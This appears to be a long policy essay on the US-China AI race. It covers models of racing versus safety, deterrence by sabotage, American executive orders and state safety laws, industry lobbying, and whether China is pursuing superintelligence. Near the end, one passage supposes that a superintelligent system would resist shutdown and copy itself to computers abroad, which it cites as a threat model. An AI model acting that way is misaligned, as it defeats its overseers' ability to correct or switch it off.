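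But the leader in the model uses its whole lead to take precautions, and a real leader might use it to go faster. For a company, the lead that matters is over its closest competitor, which may well be American. If Anthropic is nine months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of OpenAI, it can slow down for only weeks without losing its lead, unless the two companies agree to slow down together or their government makes them. More competitors also make a close rival more likely. At an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model from 67 to 83 per cent when everyone's capability is known.

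Racing to build a lead also leaves less time for safety research. Suppose the United States could reach superintelligence in 2029 with a year's lead, or in 2034 with none. The year's lead might be very useful, because researchers could spend it studying systems close to the dangerous ones. But the slower path would give them five more years in total.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman object more fundamentally to racing for a lead. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

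If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

1. China does not realise how important superintelligence is. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
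2. The United States keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because a project of this size needs huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many staff.
3. China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the lead that was supposed to pay for safety does not exist.

Their other two dangers would remain even if nobody attacked. A country could gain such an advantage only if its AI improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. The few people in charge of an AI that could defeat China's army could probably also use it to overpower Congress and the courts, so an American victory might not save American democracy.

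This argument is a strong reply to people who expect superintelligence to bring sudden dominance, but a much weaker one to those who expect AI to help armies and economies gradually and want a lead for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept that a general technological lead is a different aim.

The prediction of an attack is also weaker than it seems. By attacking, China would risk war with a nuclear power to avert a speculative danger, and its leaders may not expect superintelligence soon, or at all. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, both sides have less reason to race or to attack. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears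 of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could prevent the race. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each country would know this and so would not make such a bid.

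Deterrence through the threat of sabotage conflicts with the plan to use a lead to improve safety, since a lead large enough to be decisive would provoke sabotage. If deterrence worked, though, it might slow everyone down and give safety researchers more time.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is flawed in an important way, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack without having known its enemy's plans, but would have to act against a superintelligence project before it succeeded. To do that, it would have to recognise the project and judge how close it was to success. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that serves ordinary customers, and developers can copy a finished model to other sites. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Developers who expected sabotage might also hide their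 work and hurry to finish it, which would not make them more careful.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding destabilising new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only once Root includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that pursue the wrong goals. Repeated play can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but in Root's it does not produce cooperation by itself.

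Others at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to advanced AI, whoever develops it first. A country that could withstand a rival's superintelligence would have less reason to rush or to attack, but superintelligence doesn't exist yet and nobody knows how to prepare for it.

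In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable, not less, if the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. However, faster development would not solve the problem of control, since developers would have less time to make the AI safe.

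### How theft shortens a lead

A lead lasts only as long as the leader can keep its secrets. A finished model's parameters are stored in a file, so a spy who steals it gets the result of billions of dollars of work. The Soviet Union obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under wartime secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a theft that cut a lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would halve the leader's safety.

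Better security would help, but Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme measures, such as disconnecting computers from the internet and watching staff closely, could drive away good researchers. Concentrating the work in one place would also make it easier to destroy. They see a dilemma in which China keeps up if its espionage works and may attack if it doesn't. This is slightly oversimplified, because spies might steal enough to reassure Beijing without closing the gap.

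Theft also weakens the case for racing. If espionage would make any advantage short-lived, as some analysts think, then coming first is worth less.

The leader could instead share some knowledge on purpose. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leader passes on certain discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making weapons. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow.

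### What the models leave out

All these models assume that safety work slows developers down, but they can't show whether it does. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers want an AI that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data. Abraham and colleagues add that a developer that rushes might cause a minor accident and provoke a public backlash that slows it down, in which case being careful could be faster.

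They also mention that coming second might have advantages. Chinese developers, who already do good business with models slightly behind the best, may not see second place as a disaster. Grace (2026) goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

In most of the models, the race has a single finish line and a disaster ends it. Developers in these models cannot have a small accident, learn from it and improve, as airlines did. The models therefore probably overestimate the danger of any one rushed release, unless a single mistake could be fatal.

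These models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. In reality, an American president may want caution while several companies race, or a company may want to slow down while its government urges it on. No model can show how companies and officials have actually behaved.

The most important omission may be that the two governments can disagree about the danger. Suppose Washington believes the shared cost in the RAND example is 30 and Beijing believes it is 10. Beijing will rush whatever Washington does, and if Washington realises this, it will rush too, even though it thinks both countries would be better off being careful. The same would happen if the beliefs were reversed. Evidence that AI is dangerous may therefore do little to slow the race until both governments believe it.

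## In practice, has rivalry with China weakened AI safety rules?

Rivalry with China has helped delay or weaken several American AI safety measures. In every case, though, the people who cited the rivalry also had commercial or political reasons to oppose the measure, and several states have passed safety laws anyway. AI companies have also loosened their own safety promises, but apparently more because of competition with each other than with China.

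### The order that Trump would not sign

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at attacking software to release publicly. Officials from several agencies then spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which developers could voluntarily show such models to the government before releasing them. The aim was to find and fix flaws in important software before criminals or foreign hackers had the same tools.

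The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

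David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had phoned Trump to object to the executive order. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and let China take the lead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, had indicated that they supported the order.

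Reporters have offered several other explanations. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays reports that some of the chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation". His officials were also quarrelling. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the testing, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked the economic adviser Kevin Hassett after he suggested a system like the one for approving drugs.

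Trump's statement is good evidence that China mattered, and presidents rarely give their reasons so plainly. But it may overstate China's role, because protecting the lead over China is easier to cite in public than phone calls from billionaires.

### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), matches the leaked draft almost word for word.

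| Provision | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before "other trusted partners" | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing of new models | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA, using a classified test of cyber abilities | The same |
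| Commerce Department's role | Consultation with the head of its standards institute | Consultation with the Commerce Secretary, through that institute |

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many news reports described this period as the wait before public release. But those partners would have the model before the public did, so the whole process could take longer than a month. A developer can also skip the process.

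CyberScoop reported that Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR, that Sacks had "lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document. Cooksey is right about the text, but the window was the only part likely to delay developers much, so cutting it by two-thirds was a real concession.

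There was also a practical case for a shorter window. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. With 90 days for each, the government's testers might have had to test all six at once, and it is unclear whether they have the staff for that.

The objections therefore led to the loss of 12 days and of up to 60 days of voluntary testing per model. That effect is modest, but so was the draft, which dealt only with cyber abilities and left out biological weapons and loss of human control. Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that voluntary review has become the most this administration will accept, rather than a minimum it could build on. Fear of China may have helped to set that limit before anyone wrote the draft, but no public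 document shows how much.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was stricter. It would have required developers of the largest models to follow written safety protocols, take "reasonable care" to avoid causing catastrophes and keep the ability to shut their models down (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website against SB 1047. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for voters to send, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Opponents raised many other objections. Fortune (2024) reported that they found the bill vague, feared liability for what customers did with their models, and expected it to hurt start-ups and open-source developers.

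OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once in its four-page letter against SB 1047. It mainly argued that the federal government should handle national security risks because federal agencies have the expertise and resources. This is a reasonable argument about who should regulate, but Congress had not passed a law to do this and still hasn't. Not everyone who worried about losing to China opposed the bill. Musk publicly supported it, less than two years before he reportedly lobbied against a much weaker federal order.

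Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention China. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of their use, and so might miss small but dangerous ones. He also said that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that the state relied on. He seems to have been worried about competition for companies and talent rather than rivalry with China. Lobbyists may have talked about China in private, but it plays a small part in the public record of the veto.

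A year later Newsom signed the milder SB 53, which leaves out SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

Beating China became the official framework for US AI policy in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, then said R1 had proved Trump right, because Biden's order "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. But the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order six months earlier, so R1 cannot have caused the revocation.

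The AI Action Plan followed in July. Its first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) recounts that Trump presented it at an event called "Winning the AI Race" and said there that America had started the race and would win it. The plan told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, speed up the building of data centres and buy more AI themselves. It also discouraged state regulation by suggesting that federal AI money go to states with lighter rules.

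Companies had asked for much of this in the same terms. The Wire China lists their requests as new energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted material and an end to state regulation. In its submission to the government, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Copyright seems relevant to national security only if, as OpenAI argued, American models would otherwise fall behind Chinese ones trained on books that American companies could not use.

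However, the plan also supported some kinds of safety work. It recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. An administration that wants to win a race still doesn't want its own models to help terrorists or fail when its military uses them.

In December 2025, Trump followed up on the plan's objections to state AI laws with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court.

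The plan may also have made safety harder to promote in China. The China researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when Washington published it, and one Chinese participant complained that its first line undercut people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but one country's race narrative could plausibly weaken safety in the other in this way.

### How companies have used the argument

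The fullest history is a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, which one of the four summarised in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They traced the argument through advertisements, white papers, company submissions and testimony to Congress, and the article adds interviews with China specialists. Some of their examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
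- In 2018 Zuckerberg, testifying after a privacy scandal, warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors.
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million contract with the Pentagon in 2022.
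- In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

These examples show convincingly that companies use the argument when it suits them, and did so years before ChatGPT. They are much weaker evidence that it works, because they include only cases in which someone used the argument, with no comparison group of bills that faced the same lobbying but no talk of China. Companies also use it on both sides of the same question. Nvidia cites competition with China as a reason to sell chips there, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic says that selling them is "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

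The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds the centre where the article's author works. This disclosure doesn't cover the paper. The foundation is a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risks, so it may welcome evidence that companies exaggerate the Chinese threat to avoid regulation. But the article also gives an unflattering account of how researchers and institutes that the foundation funded helped persuade the Biden administration that it was in a race with China for AGI.

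*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often raised rivalry between countries and that several senators then repeated the argument. One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, used a different version, presenting regulation itself as the Chinese option by warning senators against copying China's "state-driven approach". The two versions are hard to reconcile, because a country that regulates more heavily should be easier to beat.

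By 2025 both parties accepted the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that talk of an arms race has led Washington to sacrifice regulation, quotes a Senate hearing that May. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two years earlier Altman had urged the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. By 2025 OpenAI had more to lose from licensing, and the new administration disliked regulation anyway, so China is at most part of the reason for the change.

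### Are companies racing China or each other?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

Those competitors could include Chinese companies, but American companies are much closer rivals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had replaced it by 17 November, while Chinese developers were still months behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the stronger view that the race to AGI "is between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

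Other evidence suggests that American competition matters more to companies than Chinese competition. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days as it tried to stay ahead of rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI.

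The Pentagon has also pressured companies. In early 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

A company that drops a promise to pause may still pause. Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

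The delay will probably do little to slow AI development as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is plausible because other developers will carry on and Anthropic will continue its smaller experiments. The extra weeks could still make Anthropic's next model safer or harder to steal, which the estimate doesn't measure.

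Critics think a company should not be free to choose. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the center's newsletter.

If a six-week pause at one company gives the world only two or three extra days, a company's promise to pause on its own does little for the public. That supports Anthropic's case for dropping its promise, but it is also a good argument for rules that make every American developer wait. Such rules would remove each company's fear of its American competitors, but not the fear of China. This may be why the China argument matters more in Washington, where officials could bind all American companies at once, than inside any one company.

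### Rules that passed anyway

The states are the best evidence that the argument for loosening AI rules to compete with China often fails. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, although Cruz and others had presented it as a way to beat China. California then passed SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers in New York will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Lobbying had some effect, since the legislature's original bill set that fine at up to $10 million.

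Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Outside audits were among the requirements Newsom vetoed two years earlier. Illinois passed them despite the federal task force and a well-funded industry campaign, which suggests that the argument about China has lost some influence in state politics, or never had much.

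Trump's position has also moved, though not steadily. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Trump now treats competition with China as a limit on how strict guardrails may be, rather than a reason to reject them. That is progress for supporters of regulation, but the task force cannot require anything of developers unless Congress or an existing law gives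 it that power.

National security concerns have at times made Washington stricter on AI than its rhetoric suggests. After Mythos appeared, the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to it. Kahn calls this "ad hoc licensing", and it came close to the licensing the administration had officially ruled out. The White House did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests.

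Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) describes the June order as a turn away from a hands-off policy. Fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks drove much of that turn, and China contributes to this fear because American officials already accuse Chinese hackers of breaking into critical infrastructure. Rivalry with China, which Trump gave as his reason for postponing the order, was therefore also one reason to have it. But fear of cyberattacks mainly favours testing for hacking and weapons risks, and does little to support safeguards against an AI system escaping its developer's control.

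### What nobody has measured

No American or Chinese developer publishes safety spending figures that outsiders can compare from year to year, which would help show whether rivalry has reduced that spending. OpenAI did make a measurable promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Former staff told Fortune magazine that the research team never received close to that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. OpenAI's main competitors at the time were American, and it was another eight months before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington.

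Researchers could test the argument's effect on the public with a survey experiment. They would tell a random half of the respondents that a safety rule might help China, then ask everyone whether they supported the rule. No published study seems to have done this. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) comes closest. It randomly varied what Americans read about an AI arms race with China, then asked them about military investment and cooperation with China, but not about safety rules for developers.

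Polls show that many Republicans disagree with Sacks. The day after Trump postponed the order, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The poll can't show how many of them would change their minds if a president they trusted said that testing would make America lose its lead.

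## Is China trying to reach superintelligence first?

China is probably not trying to reach superintelligence first at the moment, as far as public evidence shows. In its official plans, China treats AI mainly as a way to make the economy more productive, and its developers have far less money and computing power than American ones. But some Chinese companies openly aim to build superintelligence, the state is getting more involved in the industry, and China could still join a race later.

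### What would count as evidence

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. A Chinese government with the same idea would probably:

- name AGI or superintelligence as a goal in its plans;
- pay for far more computing power than commercial uses could justify;
- concentrate the best chips and researchers in one or two projects;
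- keep the results secret;
- back companies whose leaders want to build superintelligence.

Chips are the most telling of these signs. A serious attempt would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. China is short of these chips and could hardly hide that many. Founders' statements and published plans are less reliable, because a founder may talk about superintelligence to attract investors and a government may leave its real aims out of a plan.

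### What the official plans say

The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 sets targets for using AI. The State Council wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and wants China to become an "intelligent society" by 2035. The initiative resembles Internet+, a 2015 plan to bring traditional industries online. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems.

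The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and covering 2026 to 2030, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach. That seems right, since the wording includes no numerical target, and Chinese plans often set such targets for things the government badly wants, as Made in China 2025 did for robots and batteries.

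The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could mean a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. When the Politburo called for attention to 通用人工智能 in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, it may have meant only that. But Chinese companies also use the term for AI that matches people, so the translation does not show which meaning the Politburo intended.

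Other official writing suggests the modest meaning. In the People's Daily, the National Development and Reform Commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries that adopted electricity late were poorer as a result, but the first adopters did not come to rule the others.

The US government is not clearly trying to reach superintelligence first either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Rendall and colleagues add that repeatedly loosening chip controls does not look like the behaviour of a government set on winning a race to superintelligence. In both countries, the people most committed to that goal are company leaders.

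### What Chinese companies want and what they can afford

The leaders of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all said they are pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made AGI the company's primary objective in early 2025 and that September described it as a step towards superintelligence. The figure for Zhipu below comes from Transformer, and the one for DeepSeek comes from *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

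| Company | Stated aim | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud computing and AI over three years, announced in February 2025 |
| DeepSeek | AGI | At least $12 billion, which it was raising in October 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | AGI | About $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing |

Alibaba's budget is large, but Amazon invested more than $100 billion in 2025 alone, though not all of it in AI. Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI, more than six times what Zhipu has raised in total. DeepSeek's new funding would narrow the gap for one company, and Peng notes that it would be among the largest private funding rounds for any AI company. Even with that funding, DeepSeek would have no legal way to obtain some chips.

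Chinese ideas about how to reach AGI are also more varied than American ones. Most leading American developers are trying to reach it with ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that this will work and thinks AGI needs a body. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, also thinks it needs one. If they persuade the government, some of the money for AI will go to robots instead of giant data centres.

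### Computing power and secrecy

China has made no concerted move to pool its computing power, according to Transformer. At least nine large developers compete for scarce chips. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) find in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that developers in China depend largely on advanced chips accessed through partners abroad to train frontier models. Rented machines abroad would be a strange basis for a national superintelligence project, because an American rule could cut off access to them.

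There is also little secrecy. Chinese developers publish papers on their methods and release the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American labs keep theirs private. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no race to AGI is under way in either country, partly because neither has imposed the controls that surrounded nuclear weapons.

However, China has become more protective. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. China introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, but *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, expects open-weight releases to continue. It would be worrying if DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing their best models, though they might do so just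 to make more money.

### The case that the race is an American story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book, Cambridge AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Some of these actors believe the story, and others may use it to win contracts or avoid regulation.

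*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI will one day let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely, which is the idea behind the race. But he disputes the claim that China is already acting on this belief.

Matt Sheehan reaches a similar view from Chinese policy documents. He describes the Communist Party's attitude to AI as "very instrumental", meaning it asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who wrote the Cairo Review essay, also rejects the idea of a two-country race. Graham Webster of Stanford University finds little in China like the American story of one heroic lab leading humanity into a new era.

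This is good evidence about what Chinese officials say and publish, from people who know the subject well, but the sources are less independent than they look. Transformer's article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also Rendall's two co-authors, and the paper by all three relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter. None of these writers has access to what Xi's advisers tell him in private, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

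### The case that China is racing, or soon could be

Talk of superintelligence is increasing in China. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report, published soon after Wu's speech, that some Americans had begun to notice. Wu may well mean what he says, though Alibaba sells cloud computing and benefits when customers expect AI to become enormously powerful.

The Chinese state is also becoming more involved in AI companies. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese news, reports that the national semiconductor fund was negotiating in May to lead an investment in DeepSeek, which would be its first public stake in a developer of language models. In April, Beijing blocked Meta from buying Manus, which makes AI agents. These are signs that Beijing considers AI strategic, and the Pentagon bought a stake in a rare earth mine for similar reasons. But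 Beijing's moves are only weak evidence that it is trying to reach superintelligence.

A better argument is that diffusion today could support a race later. Companies that sell AI to factories and hospitals earn money for research, train engineers and give Chinese chip makers steady orders. As a reason to doubt that China is racing, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says that betting everything on larger models would make little sense for Chinese labs, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. But if scarcity explains the strategy, it could change once Chinese factories make enough chips, and the government could then direct the chips to a few companies fairly quickly.

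The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore shows more about what China can do than about what it would do with more chips. Americans who are confident that China will never race to superintelligence are probably relying too much on the AI+ Initiative, which is a plan for a country short of chips.

### How the belief could make itself true

If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing to superintelligence, they could provoke China into doing so. They might restrict more chip exports, relax rules for American developers and talk openly about dominance. Chinese officials who had thought of AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, might then see a rival trying to build a decisive weapon and start their own project. American officials would take that project as proof that they had been right.

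Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but many Americans believed it was far ahead. The United States built about a thousand, and the Soviet Union then built more than that. The Soviet Union might have done so anyway, which is why it is hard to prove that a false belief caused an arms race.

Suspicion between the US and China is already making restraint harder to discuss. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help only China. Beijing may have feared that a slowdown would freeze China in second place rather than help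 it catch up, or it may not have thought the danger was real.

Chinese leaders have also warned against racing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior officials, cautioned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025. He gave up nothing by saying this, since China was behind, but his warning gave Washington an opening to ask what restraint Beijing would accept.

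### China's rules on AI safety

China has more binding AI rules than the United States has at the federal level, but most deal with content, consumers and social order. In April 2026, for example, the CAC (China's chief AI regulator) and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final version as softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children.

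China's rules cover the most extreme risks much less thoroughly. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI legislation, says that developers of frontier models do not have to regularly red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes her as saying that regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

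The AI Safety Governance Framework covers these risks, but it is voluntary guidance. It has listed loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction among the dangers since its first version in 2024. The standards committee behind it, TC260, also has a new working group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that the group's chair, Zhou Bowen of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting in March. Standards like these can become binding if a regulator refers to them. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led project, a safety benchmark for large models that covers more everyday risks, such as data leaks and false answers.

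Beijing seems to worry less than many American researchers about AI escaping human control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. This is indirect evidence that China isn't racing, since a government that expected AGI soon would have less reason to put off the problem. It also suggests that China's restraint comes more from doubt about AGI than from fear of it, and a single impressive model could remove that doubt.

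Some of the confidence comes from faith in the state. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. The Chinese government could do this faster than most. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligent system would have strong reasons to prevent a shutdown and could first copy itself to other computers, including ones outside China.

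### Chinese safety research and what laboratories do

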